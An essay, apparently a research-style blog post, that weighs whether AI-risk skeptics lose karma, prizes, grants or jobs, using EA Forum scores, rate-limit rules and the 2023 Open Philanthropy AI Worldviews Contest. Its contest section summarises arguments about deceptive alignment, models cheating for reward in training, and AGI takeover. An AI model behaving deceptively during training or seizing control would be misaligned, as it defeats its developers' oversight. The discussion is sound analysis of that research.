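|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Apr 2023 | Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn | Quintin Pope | Argument | 43 | 2 |
| 14 Apr 2023 | "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" by Robin Hanson (link) | Arjun Panickssery | Risk | 41 | 3 |
| 18 Apr 2023 | World and Mind in Artificial Intelligence | Arturo Macias | Argument | 6 | 3 |
| 21 Apr 2023 | Notes on "the hot mess theory of AI misalignment" | JakubK | Argument | 44 | 3 |
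| 8 May 2023 | How "AGI" could end up being many different specialized AI's | titotal | AGI | 31 | 2 |
| 17 May 2023 | Why AGI systems will not be fanatical maximisers | titotal | Argument | 43 | 3 |
| 26 May 2023 | Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons | titotal | AGI | 59 | 0 |
| 29 May 2023 | Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe | cdkg | Risk | 29 | 6 |
| 30 May 2023 | The bullseye framework | titotal | Risk | 76 | 15 |
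| 31 May 2023 | Exponential AI takeoff is a myth | Christoph Hartmann | AGI | 48 | 11 |
| 14 May 2024 | No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data (link) | Noah Varley | AGI | 36 | 2 |
| 21 May 2024 | Are AI risks tractable? | defun | Other | 23 | 1 |
| 22 May 2024 | Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis | Global Priorities Institute | Argument | 47 | 16 |
| 30 May 2024 | titotal on AI risk scepticism | Vasco Grilo | Risk | 77 | 3 |
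| 4 Nov 2024 | Should AI X-Risk Worriers Short the Market? | postlibertarian | Other | 14 | 1 |
| 9 Nov 2024 | Cutting AI Safety down to size | Holly Elmore | Other | 91 | 5 |
| 15 Nov 2024 | Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Otto | Other | 12 | 6 |
| 3 Dec 2024 | Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk | Andrew Critch | Other | 14 | 1 |
| 12 Dec 2024 | The Dissolution of AI Safety | Roko | Other | −7 | 0 |
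| 29 Dec 2024 | What predictions from theoretical AI Safety research have been confirmed? | freedomandutility | Other | 43 | 10 |

The comparison posts come from roughly the first 150 entries on the EA Forum's *AI safety* page, in a copy from 7 June 2026. Sixty-one of those entries date from the same months and don't carry the skepticism tag.

| Months | Skepticism tag: posts | Median karma | Mean karma | AI safety: posts | Median karma | Mean karma |
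|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–May 2023 | 10 | 43 | 42 | 25 | 41 | 51 |
| May 2024 | 4 | 41.5 | 46 | 12 | 27.5 | 47 |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | 6 | 14 | 28 | 24 | 21 | 35 |
| All | 20 | 42 | 39 | 61 | 31 | 44 |

The typical tagged post did about as well as the typical AI safety post, or slightly better. The AI safety posts have the higher mean because a few of them scored very high. Seven of the 61 passed 100 points, led by Richard Ngo's career advice with 211, and none of the 20 tagged posts did. That difference could easily be luck, because if tagged posts had the same chance of passing 100, a group of 20 would include none that did about 9% of the time. In the whole tag, 23 posts had at least 100 points.

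Only 13 of the 20 posts are clearly skeptical, and all 13 date from 2023 or May 2024. Their median score is 43. The late 2024 row therefore provides almost no evidence about skeptics, and its highest-scoring post is by Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. The four posts labelled "Risk" come closest to AI risk skepticism as defined here, and they scored 29, 41, 76 and 77. Readers were evidently willing to upvote the skeptical conclusion as well as the occasional technical objection, though four posts is a very small sample.

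These figures are only illustrative. The AI safety list includes job notices, event reports and news links, which rarely score highly. Without those and the brief questions, about 15 essays from April and May 2023 remain, and their median score is 45, almost the same as that of the tagged posts. Nobody has matched the two groups for quality, length or how well known their authors were. The two lists were copied on different dates, but this hardly matters here because the scores of the ten posts that appear on both differ by no more than two points.

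The tagged posts may make the reception of skeptical posts look better than it was, because users apply the tag by hand, sometimes long after a post is published. According to the tag's history on the EA Forum, users added several of titotal's older posts around May 2024, including one from September 2022. A skeptical post by someone less well known might get few votes and never be tagged.

Six of the roughly 180 posts had negative scores in September 2026, and three of those had no comments. Years earlier, a Forum user had looked up a batch of posts with negative karma and found that every one had a comment explaining what was wrong with it. The three posts without comments don't fit that pattern. One of them, a July 2026 post claiming that *AI 2027* misrepresented scientific reports, had −2 points. The same user's previous post about mistakes in *AI 2027* had 0 points and no comments. Readers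 had upvoted Titotal's criticism of *AI 2027*, so the subject alone can't explain these low scores.

### The same writers on different subjects

Comparing posts by the same writer removes some of the differences between authors. At first sight, the scores of Lukas Trötzmüller's two posts on arguments about AI safety suggest that the Forum prefers skeptics. His July 2022 list of skeptics' arguments had 293 points on 13 September 2026. *AI Safety Arguments* (2023), which announced an interactive guide he made with Vael Gates, had 32 points and five comments in an undated copy.

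But Trötzmüller wasn't a skeptic, and he offered the list to help people explain AI safety better. People who thought the skeptics were wrong had a good reason to upvote it, because it showed them what they needed to answer, so its upvotes are weak evidence that the Forum welcomes skepticism.

The list was also a half-hour read, full of quotations from other members, while the later post was a short advertisement for a website built mostly on Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers. The site asks readers whether they agree with an argument, lets them choose an objection, and then shows them a reply to it. Its makers wondered whether giving people lots of text to counter their views might create resistance. An essay will usually get more votes than a notice about a website, regardless of what either says about AI.

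Titotal's posts are a better test, because titotal is a skeptic and has written many. Thirteen carry the tag, and their median score in September 2026 was 59 points. The *AI 2027* critique scored highest, with 286, followed by the post about motivation gaps, with 219. "The bullseye framework", subtitled "My case against AI doom", had 76. In June 2026 titotal asked whether top estimates of existential risk are 50,000 times too high, and three months later that post had 58 points and 30 comments.

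That pattern fits the suspicion that members prefer criticism that doesn't undermine the main cause, but it also fits more ordinary explanations. *AI 2027* was famous, so many people were already interested in a detailed critique of it, whereas a 33-minute post about a statistical problem in risk estimates is demanding to read. A famous target also seems to have helped Quintin Pope. His objections to an interview with Yudkowsky had 166 points, and his post on evolution three weeks later had 43.

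Barnett's skeptical posts still received positive scores on the Forum after he co-founded Mechanize, although some members criticized him on X. As of September 2026, his January post rejecting the longtermist argument against speeding up AI had 64 points, and his March post arguing that AI risks aren't fundamentally unique had 20.

Several skeptical essays also appeared on LessWrong, where readers care even more about AI. These are four of them, with Forum counts from September 2026 and LessWrong counts from LessWrong's *Object-Level AI Risk Skepticism* page, in a copy no older than February 2024:

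| Essay | Forum karma | Forum comments | LessWrong karma | LessWrong comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case | 287 | 23 | 369 | 124 |
| My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" | 166 | 21 | 357 | 225 |
| Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom | 84 | 15 | 99 | 178 |
| Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default | 54 | 26 | 89 | 29 |

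The higher scores on LessWrong don't show that it is friendlier to skeptics, because the two sites differ in users and traffic. Still, worry about AI is the norm on LessWrong, and each of these essays got more points there than on the Forum. Belrose's post on counting arguments drew 15 comments on the Forum and 178 on LessWrong, and its author might remember the 178 comments better than the 99 points.

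Criticism of effective altruist organisations can score highly on the Forum. A copy of its *Criticism of effective altruist organizations* page from November 2023 or later includes a 337-point post arguing that StrongMinds shouldn't be a top-rated charity and a 524-point post urging Open Philanthropy to move most of its near-term funding to animal welfare. A critique of the AI safety lab Redwood Research had 338 points in the June 2026 copy. But voters who want charities and labs to do better may still resist the claim that the problem a lab works on barely exists.

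### Bouchard's complaint about comments

Votes on comments may be better evidence of punishment than votes on posts. Posts take time to write and tend to attract people who are interested in them, while people write comments in the middle of arguments. In December 2025, Bouchard complained that people downvote comments because they disagree, or judge a comment's quality by whether they agree with it. The Forum's rate limits then discourage unpopular opinions by silencing the people who hold them.

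Forum users had rated her writing positively overall, even while the site's software was limiting her comments. She had more than 1,000 karma, and all 24 of her posts had positive scores. Her posts and comments averaged 2.3 points each, excluding the point that the site gives automatically.

Eleven of her posts carry the skepticism tag, though most of them are about near-term AGI. In September 2026 they had between 8 and 56 points each, with a median of 19. Together they had 262 points and 265 comments, or about one comment per point, compared with one for every eight points in the sample of 20 posts above. Some of the comments are her own replies, but she clearly got much more argument per point than the average author in that sample.

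Comments on both sides scored well in one of her threads. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (2025), she compared the movement to a car running red lights and hoped that a crash in AI investment would make members rethink their belief in imminent AGI. The post had 39 points in an undated copy of the thread. In the top reply, which had 38, a commenter said that members do overestimate how close AGI is, but that her evidence didn't justify her confidence and that even a 10% chance would justify the movement's work on AI. Another commenter, whose comment had 21, thought this reply could be "dangerously wrong" because AI safety takes resources from work on problems such as nuclear weapons.

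Bouchard's best evidence is two of her own comments, which she says were correct but got negative scores. In one, she criticised the method of a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which later accepted the criticism and revised its report. In the other, she tried to correct someone's use of a technical term in machine learning. If her account is right, readers downvoted accurate information at least once, though we don't know why. A correct comment can still be rude, beside the point or badly argued.

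Someone on the LessWrong side, discussing a similar complaint there, called technical comments a legitimately tricky problem. Voters who lack the background may downvote a true statement, which would distort karma even without rate limits.

Kwa thought that voters had often found Bouchard's reasoning bad. He compared her average with his own, about 10 points per post or comment, but allowed that his opinions might simply be more popular. Bouchard predicted that if Kwa argued under a pseudonym that near-term AGI is highly unlikely, his average would fall a lot, however much care he took. Nobody seems to have tried this, but it would be a decent experiment, especially if he also defended the opposite view under a second pseudonym.

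### How a few votes can trigger a limit

*Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* describes several limits based on the net score of a user's last 20 posts and comments. Suppose a user has written 19 comments with one ordinary upvote each, for a total of 19 points. Twelve people then give the user's twentieth comment ordinary upvotes worth one point each, and four people with 10,000 karma give it strong downvotes worth nine points each.

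- The twentieth comment scores 12 − 36 = −24.
- The user's recent karma is 19 − 24 = −5.
- At least four people have downvoted the user.

That is enough to trigger a limit of one comment a day, if the rules apply to the user in full. Three times as many people liked the controversial comment as disliked it. The 20 comments received 31 upvotes and 4 downvotes in total, so the user would have had 27 points if every vote had counted equally.

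Kwa suggested ignoring any part of a comment's score below about −10. The same user would then have 19 − 10 = 9 points and face no limit, while someone with several heavily downvoted comments would still be limited. This seems a sensible way to distinguish a person who is often disruptive from one who has made a single very unpopular comment.

A limit on commenting also lasts longer for users whose views are less popular, even if they write equally well. Bouchard could write one comment a day and needed 25 net points from new comments to end her limit. This would take 11 days at her average of 2.3 points per comment, but three at Kwa's average. Bouchard said she could have ended the limit by deleting the unpopular comment, and thought she had seen others do this, but she preferred the limit to censoring herself.

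The Forum's moderators gave a different reason for adopting LessWrong's limits. They had noticed more new users posting a lot of low-quality, AI-generated text, and hoped the limits would keep the site readable. Those concerns support slowing down new accounts but give little reason to restrict someone with a long record. Toby Tremlett later defended the restriction on Bouchard by citing her manner of arguing, but that restriction was a decision by moderators, not a result of this automatic system.

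Other users had proposed safeguards. One wanted low-karma users to have a quick appeal to a moderator who wouldn't assume that the software was right. Someone on LessWrong suggested a separate button for voters who think a person should be rate limited. Only those votes would count towards the minimum number of downvoters, so voters would know when they were helping to rate limit someone.

A newcomer reported a harsher experience in a post about dissent on the Forum. They said they had waited at least five days before each of two posts because their karma was negative. Most of the negative karma came from a single comment about the irony of debating "AI rights" when people still contest basic human rights, and they said none of the downvoters had explained why. The newcomer then posted an argument that AI is already unsafe because its training data reflects human domination, and said that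 people downvoted it within hours without commenting.

This person thought AI was already dangerous, so they weren't an AI risk skeptic, and their most downvoted comment was about another subject. Their case shows that the system can shut out a newcomer after one unpopular remark, but not that it singles out skeptics. The five-day wait also doesn't match LessWrong's published thresholds, so the Forum may have been using its own.

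One reader replied that every intellectual community treats some claims as starting points, some as mistaken but worth discussing, and others as too misguided to discuss. Biologists, for example, don't reopen the case for evolution whenever someone asks. The reader argued that leaving some ideas unanswered therefore doesn't prove a community is dogmatic, and that people rarely think their own ideas are that misguided. The reader agreed that dismissing too much would be bad, but thought reliable evidence either way was hard to find.

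### What a score leaves out

A post's score is a net total, so it doesn't show how divided readers were. If all votes have equal weight, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes scores 20 points, the same as a post with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. If a skeptic wrote the first post, a table of karma wouldn't show the 30 downvotes. Separate counts of upvotes and downvotes, like those in *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, would be much more useful here than more totals.

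A small group's votes can also look like a consensus. During a 2023 argument about a charity evaluator, JWS complained of "drive-by downvoting", in which people with high karma cast very strong votes and few explained why. One reply proposed capping the share of a post's positive karma that could come from strong votes, so that a high score would need broad support. Another explained that the site doesn't display how many votes of each kind a comment has received because, in a thread with few participants, readers could work out who had cast them.

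Users also differ in how often they cast strong votes. Someone with 100 karma who casts one on everything moves each score by three points, while someone with 10,000 karma who rarely casts one usually moves a score by two. The first person may therefore have more influence over the scores on skeptics' comments, even though the Forum gives the second more voting power.

A downvote may reflect a post's tone or who wrote it. One user defended downvoting a post by an established member because it had produced "much more heat than light", and said they might not have downvoted a newcomer for writing the same thing. Their test was whether they wanted more posts like it. A reader applying that test could downvote a skeptical post for being snide, repetitive or wrong, and the score would not show which. Another user said that when they don't explain a downvote, it is mostly for lack of time and occasionally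 for social reasons.

High karma scores don't reliably identify the posts that people value later. One user compared karma with the results of a review in which members voted on the best posts from effective altruism's first decade. The correlation was 0.47, by a rough method, and more than half of the posts in the review weren't among the 371 with the most karma. A modest score for a skeptical essay might therefore be weak evidence of how useful readers eventually found it.

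None of these figures include the people whom votes discourage most. In *Sharing my experience on the EA Forum*, a new contributor described hesitating to post, revising carefully, and then getting downvotes they couldn't explain. They suggested that the site show a notice before anyone downvotes a person who has contributed little. We know about this experience because the contributor posted again. The March 2024 thread *Why are you reluctant to write on the EA Forum?* offered an anonymous form for people who wouldn't answer in public. A similar form about AI skepticism would tell us more than any number of scores on published posts.

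Michaël Trazzi, who posted an interview with the skeptical neuroscientist Blake Richards in June 2022, said he had felt no pushback on the Forum for suggesting that skeptics might be right. He added that he hadn't meant to suggest this. He wanted to show how AI safety researchers and machine learning researchers could have a constructive conversation, so he was in much the same position as Trötzmüller.

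Forum voters may also differ from the people whose opinions matter most to a skeptic's career. One AI safety researcher and executive wrote that they didn't feel welcome on the Forum and expected hostility there because of their influence in the field. They said effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area mostly consider the site unrepresentative of their views and often post on LessWrong instead. If so, a skeptic could get hundreds of points for a Forum post without learning how the people who run AI safety organisations or advise their funders would react to it.

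## What prizes, grants and jobs show

Funders and employers, unlike forum voters, decide who gets grants and jobs, so their decisions are better evidence of whether skeptics lose money or work. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran a contest for people who thought it was wrong about AI.

The idea came from the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. In 2022 the fund announced a competition for essays challenging its basic assumptions about AI, and Open Philanthropy (2022) welcomed the fund's openness to criticism. FTX collapsed that November and the competition lapsed. Anyone writing a skeptical entry lost the chance of a prize because of the bankruptcy, not because of their opinions.

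In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, published on 21 November, Schukraft (2022) promised a successor to the Future Fund's competition and later added that work posted since 23 September would be eligible. The prizes were much smaller, but Open Philanthropy (2023) hoped they would encourage people to publish what they had started for the earlier competition.

### Paying for challenges

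Each essay had to address either how likely it is that someone will develop AGI by January 2043 or, assuming someone develops it by 2070, how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe through losing control of it.

The judges were Open Philanthropy employees from its global health and longtermist teams. Their own answers ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and about 5% to 50% on the second. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how much it changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on how well it clarified the concepts involved. Under these rules, an essay arguing that the risk was higher than the judges thought could win just as easily as a skeptical one.

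Even the least worried judge therefore answered the second question with a figure well above 1%. But that question assumes that AGI arrives. A judge who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it did, would put the overall risk at 2.5%, which isn't far from a skeptic's estimate.

Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants wouldn't write to suit one person's tastes. It encouraged them to post their essays on the Forum or LessWrong but didn't require it, so a skeptic who feared other members' reactions could enter without publishing. Skeptics who feared Open Philanthropy's own reaction had less protection, because the rules promised blind grading only in the first round, which only weeded out entries made in bad faith.

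There were 135 entries and six prizes. The prize money averaged $1,667 per entry, or about $17 an hour if each took 100 hours to write. Few people could live on that, but titotal's complaint about never having earned a cent from skeptical articles shows that it was more than skeptics were used to.

### What the winners argued

The two first prizes went to essays that attacked well-known reasons for alarm without estimating the overall risk. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote about timing. If people expect AI to make them very rich or to kill them, they have less reason to save, so lenders have less money to offer and long-term interest rates should rise. A standard formula in economics expresses this as

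r = ρ + σg

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how much people discount the future (including the chance that they will die), g is economic growth, and σ is how strongly they prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The actual 30-year rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

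Chow and colleagues concluded that either AI is unlikely to transform the economy in the next 30 to 50 years or investors are badly mistaken. They pointed out that anyone who believes investors are mistaken can borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety. They didn't claim in the essay that AI would be safe once it arrived, so they weren't arguing for higher or lower risk in general, although a later arrival would mean less danger in the near future.

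*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) won the other first prize. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that safety methods fail to keep up with. People who expect one often point to humans, whose abilities grew far faster than evolution could change their genes. Pope argues that this happened because animals learn a great deal during their lives but lose almost all of it when they die. Once humans could pass on even a tiny part of what they learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes, by his rough estimate. AI developers already use most of their computing power for learning, so he sees no similar inefficiency that a future system could suddenly exploit.

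Pope still thought AI might improve very quickly, for example by contributing to AI research, but he expected this to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to manage. He argues for lower risk, but his essay removes only one reason to expect disaster.

A second prize went to Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. A deceptively aligned system has a goal its developers didn't intend, and it behaves well during training so that it can pursue that goal later. For this to happen, the system needs long-term goals and must know that it is in training. Wheaton argued that it would also have to develop its own long-term goal before it understood what its developers wanted, or at about the same time. He thought it was far more likely to understand what they wanted first, because language models learn ideas such as following instructions early on, and ordinary training doesn't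 reward them for doing worse now to gain something much later.

Many AI catastrophe scenarios depend on this kind of deception, so Wheaton's argument, if correct, would lower the total risk, though not necessarily to a small amount. His argument didn't cover systems that cheat to get more reward in training, and he suggested studying them as one alternative to work on deception.

The other second prize is harder to classify. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Zach Freitas-Groff, compared advanced AI with things we have more data on, such as new species that drove others extinct, earlier inventions that looked threatening, and consumer products with serious defects. Depending on how he combined the comparisons, the average chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from about 0.03% to 4%. The average estimate of the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control was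 much higher, at 16% to 26%. He thought the existential risk, which includes permanent loss of control, should fall between the two ranges. He called the result "a non-speculative case for concern" and said his own final estimates were higher than these starting points.

Michael Cohen's third-prize essay argued that an AI system trained to imitate people would be imitating them very badly if it took over the world and killed everyone, since no human has ever done this. A later version, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), answers six opposing arguments. But Cohen and Hutter allow that other kinds of AI may pose an extinction risk, so someone could accept their whole case and still be very worried.

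Only the last winner, Bates, gave a skeptical estimate of the overall risk of catastrophe. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which he had written for the Future Fund's competition, he calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI and concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

| Winner | Prize | Main claim | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow, Halperin and Mazlish | $50,000 | Markets don't expect AGI soon | Neither |
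| Pope | $50,000 | Evolution is no guide to sudden jumps in AI | Lower |
| Wheaton | $37,500 | Deceptive alignment is unlikely | Lower |
| Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Extinction is fairly unlikely, but AI may take over much of our resources | Mixed |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Systems that imitate people are probably safe | Lower, for one kind of AI |
| Bates | $25,000 | The best estimate of the risk is 1.6% | Lower |

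Four of the six winners argued for lower risk and received $137,500 between them. Nobody won by arguing for higher risk. The essay with the most clearly skeptical conclusion got one of the smallest prizes, but readers found serious problems with its method, so the small prize doesn't show that the judges disliked the conclusion.

The main problem was how Bates combined answers from a survey about the separate steps to catastrophe. Jaime Sevilla, who studies AI forecasting, objected that the method treated these answers as independent. Suppose catastrophe takes two steps, and half the people surveyed give each step a 90% chance while the other half give each step 10%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% or 1%, an average of 41%. Averaging the answers for each step first gives 50% per step, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. People who are worried about one step are often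 worried about the next, so averaging across people before multiplying can make the estimate too low.

### Did the essays change anything?

Chris Leong asked how the funder's views had changed, since the winning essays suggested it should now be less worried. Jason Schukraft, who announced the results, replied that he wouldn't say the essays had moved the judges' views "a ton". Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, said this shouldn't be surprising, because the contest looked for the best challenges to the funder's view and a challenge would naturally be more skeptical than the people it challenged. Another reader asked whether any entry had changed any judge's estimate, and if so how, but seems to have received no answer.

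Open Philanthropy's judges gave $25,000 to an essay whose best estimate was about a third of even their least worried colleague's. This is partly to Open Philanthropy's credit, because a funder that pays only the critics who persuade it isn't very tolerant. But the rules had put most of the weight on changing judges' beliefs, and a skeptic could reasonably wonder what would have changed them.

Most complaints about the judging came from people who thought the winners were too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay and was confused that the judges still rated the essay so highly. They hadn't said which of its points they found useful, so he expected almost nobody to know what to do with the results. After the essay won, he regretted not having thought to enter his rebuttal in the contest.

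Another commenter, Daniel Eth, thought it was already obvious that investors didn't expect AGI. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, saw value in testing obvious ideas against precise predictions, but doubted that news of advanced AI would raise interest rates, since rates could fall if the news made people more eager to invest. Ted Sanders defended the essay from readers who called it refuted, arguing that people with a lot of money at stake have a strong reason to predict the future correctly. Sanders had entered his own essay on timing and was disappointed that five of the six winners were about risk.

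Zach Stein-Perlman said that some of the winning essays used hopeless methods or offered very weak evidence. He wrote that he wouldn't normally criticize posts without giving detailed reasons, but he worried that readers would defer to Open Philanthropy's choices because of its high status. He recommended three other pieces of forecasting research. Two were by Ajeya Cotra, on when AI will transform the economy, and Tom Davidson, on how fast it will then improve. Open Philanthropy cited their work as representing its views, so readers might defer to those pieces for the same reason.

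Mowshowitz later read Pope's essay and answered it in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Pope had argued that we shouldn't use evolution as evidence about AI once we understand why human abilities took off and see that the same cause is absent in AI. Mowshowitz replied that this standard would rule out most comparisons between AI and anything else, and that he didn't see skeptics applying it generally. Skeptics themselves complain about double standards, and Mowshowitz was accusing them of having one. His accusation has some force, because Freitas-Groff's essay, which won a prize in the same contest, consists almost entirely of such comparisons.

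At least one serious entry on the alarmed side won no prize. A commenter called Muireall pointed to an essay by Marius Hobbhahn, which had attracted one comment and argued that Open Philanthropy's best-known forecasting method should lead people to expect advanced AI sooner. If the contest had been staged to embarrass skeptics, one would expect someone to accuse the judges of favouring alarm, but nobody in the discussion seems to have done so.

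### Grants, and the applications nobody sees

The same announcement included a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute, more than any contest winner received, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and asked forecasters and subject experts to estimate existential risks and try to change each other's minds. Schukraft wrote that its results were the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. Unlike most of the winning essays, the tournament dealt with the overall size of the risk.

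Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament itself. In December 2022 it recommended two grants to the institute worth $6.3 million over three years, and it gave the prize in September 2023, after the institute had published the results. The grants may have been unrelated to the tournament's findings, but Open Philanthropy was clearly willing to publicize those findings.

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a project in which people who disagreed about AI risk tried to work out why they disagreed. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the 22 participants as a mixture of generalist forecasters and experts. A project like this lets skeptics explain their reasoning to people who have to engage with it, which most Forum posts don't do. But funding an institute that measures disagreement is different from funding a skeptic, and the institute's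 researchers would have jobs whichever side turned out to be right.

Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), the official record of the award, lists the $225,000 under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Money budgeted for reducing AI risk therefore went to people for arguing that the risk was smaller than the funder thought.

The institute's grants averaged $2.1 million a year, a little over 1% of the $168 million the funder committed to AI safety in 2024. The small share doesn't prove unfairness, since someone who thinks a problem is minor will usually want less money to study it than someone trying to solve it. But it does leave a skeptic who wants to turn one good essay into several years of research with few obvious precedents.

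Searching grant databases for the names of skeptics would not settle whether they are treated unfairly. Most entries list an organisation, a sum and a purpose, but not the recipients' beliefs. Even a complete list of skeptics who received grants would leave out everyone who applied and was refused.

The published list doesn't show how many skeptics applied, so it can't show their success rate. Suppose it showed ten grants to skeptics, and other applicants succeeded 20% of the time. If 50 skeptics had applied, their success rate would also be 20%, which would suggest equal treatment. If 100 had applied, it would be 10%, which would suggest that the funder was biased or that the skeptics' proposals were worse.

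The contest has this problem too, even though we know the number of entries. Of the 135 entries, 4.4% won a prize. If 90 of them argued for lower risk, their four prizes give them the same 4.4% success rate. If only 45 did, 8.9% of them won, compared with 2.2% of the others. So the same list of winners could mean that the judges were indifferent to an essay's conclusion or that skeptical essays were four times as likely to win.

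Fear of rejection makes the figures even harder to interpret. A hypothetical funder normally accepts 60% of strong proposals and 10% of ordinary ones, but halves those chances for skeptics. If the other applicants submit 20 strong proposals and 80 ordinary ones, it accepts 12 and 8 of them, or 20% overall. If fear of rejection deters all skeptics except those with strong proposals, it accepts 30% of the skeptics who apply. Someone comparing these success rates would conclude that the funder favoured skeptics, even though it had halved their chances.

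A funder could answer the question much better than an outsider. It could ask applicants to estimate AI risk on a form that grantmakers don't see, and later publish how success rates varied with those estimates among proposals of similar quality. Or it could copy Mahoney's experiment on peer review by giving its grantmakers versions of the same proposal that differ only in the applicant's stated opinion. Neither method would cover skeptics whom the funder never approached.

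### Skeptics at work

David Thorstad spent three years as a researcher at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which had close ties to effective altruism. He told Pierson and Gibert in an interview, *#18 David Thorstad*, that he took the job in 2020, when universities were withdrawing offers because of the pandemic. His contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism. He wrote papers about it, organised conferences, gave talks to effective altruists and worked in a building full of them.

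He liked the movement's work on poverty and health, but wanted to push back against its turn to the long-term future. He doesn't think existential risk is very high, and he considers the focus on AI existential risk a mistake that has done harm. In his view, lobbying about extinction provoked a backlash against all AI regulation, which made it harder to deal with fraud and deepfake pornography.

His contract specified his research topics, but he was evidently free to reach his own conclusions. After the fellowship he became an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University, and at the time of the interview he was still a senior research affiliate of the institute. In May 2024 the institute itself posted on the Forum a summary of his paper against the idea of runaway AI improvement, which suggests that it didn't want to bury his work.

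Thorstad's circumstances were favourable, though. He described the post as a fairly normal academic job at first, so the institute may not have known it was hiring a future critic. If MacAskill was right that most researchers there were pretty sceptical of existential risk from AI, Thorstad wasn't alone in his views. He has never considered himself a member of the movement, and now that he has a university post he doesn't need its approval.

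The interview is a small piece of evidence about funding. Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert had received an effective altruism grant to start their podcast, and they introduced Thorstad as one of the movement's best critics. They kept editorial control of the podcast.

Thorstad also complained that philanthropic money and media attention had made it hard for academics to return to the questions about AI they had wanted to discuss. Pierson replied that she saw plenty of interest in other risks from AI, including many academic jobs in AI ethics that weren't explicitly about extinction. If she is right, a skeptic with a suitable doctorate has other possible employers, which makes rejection by the movement less damaging. Those jobs wouldn't help a skeptic without one who wants to work on malaria with money from the same donors.

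Ben Garfinkel's criticism of the classic arguments doesn't seem to have hurt his career. He later became director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that grew out of the institute where he had worked. But he had always called AI safety a high priority, so his promotion is evidence that the field accepts people who criticize its reasoning, and much weaker evidence about how it treats people who reject its conclusion. The same is true of Cohen, who has also written about regulating advanced systems with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists worried about AI.

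Barnett is closer to the kind of skeptic this dispute is about, and he apparently didn't lose his job at Epoch AI for dissenting openly. He left in 2025 with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu to found Mechanize, and as far as is publicly known, all three chose to leave.

The anger at Mechanize doesn't show how members treat doubt about AI risk, because doubting the danger is different from speeding up the technology. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a thousand might still oppose automating every job because people would lose their income, while someone who puts it at 20% might join an AI company hoping to make its products safer. A fair comparison would need two founders with similar companies who disagree about the risk. If members were equally angry with both, their objection would be to the company. Michael Dickens's complaint about the use of donors' money would apply to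 either founder.

No skeptic discussed so far has publicly named a grant or job that they lost because of their opinion of AI risk. An anonymous commenter under Cremer and Kemp's post came closest, saying that vocal disagreement "would probably destroy any prospects of getting hired or funded" by the movement's organisations. The commenter referred readers to a heavily downvoted account of their own experiences elsewhere in the thread. But the remark is a prediction, and it was about disagreement with the movement in general.

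The absence of a documented case is weak evidence that funders don't refuse skeptics grants because of their views. Skeptics have complained in detail about downvotes, insults and rate limits, so one who could prove such a refusal would have had good reason to publish the proof. But funders seldom explain a rejection fully, and a skeptic who hopes to apply again has a reason not to complain publicly.

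### Should a funder prefer people who agree with it?

Even if a skeptic found proof that a funder had turned them down for their views, members would still disagree about whether that was unfair, as they did in the comments on Cremer and Kemp's post. A commenter called Guy wrote that funding shouldn't depend on agreement with the funder. Another found this very strange, arguing that an animal rights funder may surely prefer applicants who care about animals, and a Christian funder may prefer applicants who believe the Bible.

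Another commenter thought the two might not really disagree. A funder that wants research to improve our understanding of a subject should judge researchers by the quality of their work, not their conclusions, but it can still require them to work on that subject. Thorstad's contract at Oxford is a rough example of this.

The distinction works well for the clearest cases. An organisation that builds tools to stop AI systems from deceiving their users may reasonably doubt that someone who thinks the problem is imaginary will work hard on those tools. Preferring people who believe the problem is real doesn't make the tools worse, but if an organisation exists to estimate how dangerous AI is, the same preference makes its estimates less reliable.

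Suppose ten equally careful researchers estimate the risk at 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%, an average of 9.5%. A funder finds the higher estimates more convincing and renews grants only for the five researchers who gave them. The average among those still working on the question is now 16.6%. Nobody has lied or changed their mind, but the average expert estimate is almost twice as high. The funder may then cite it as a reason to spend more.

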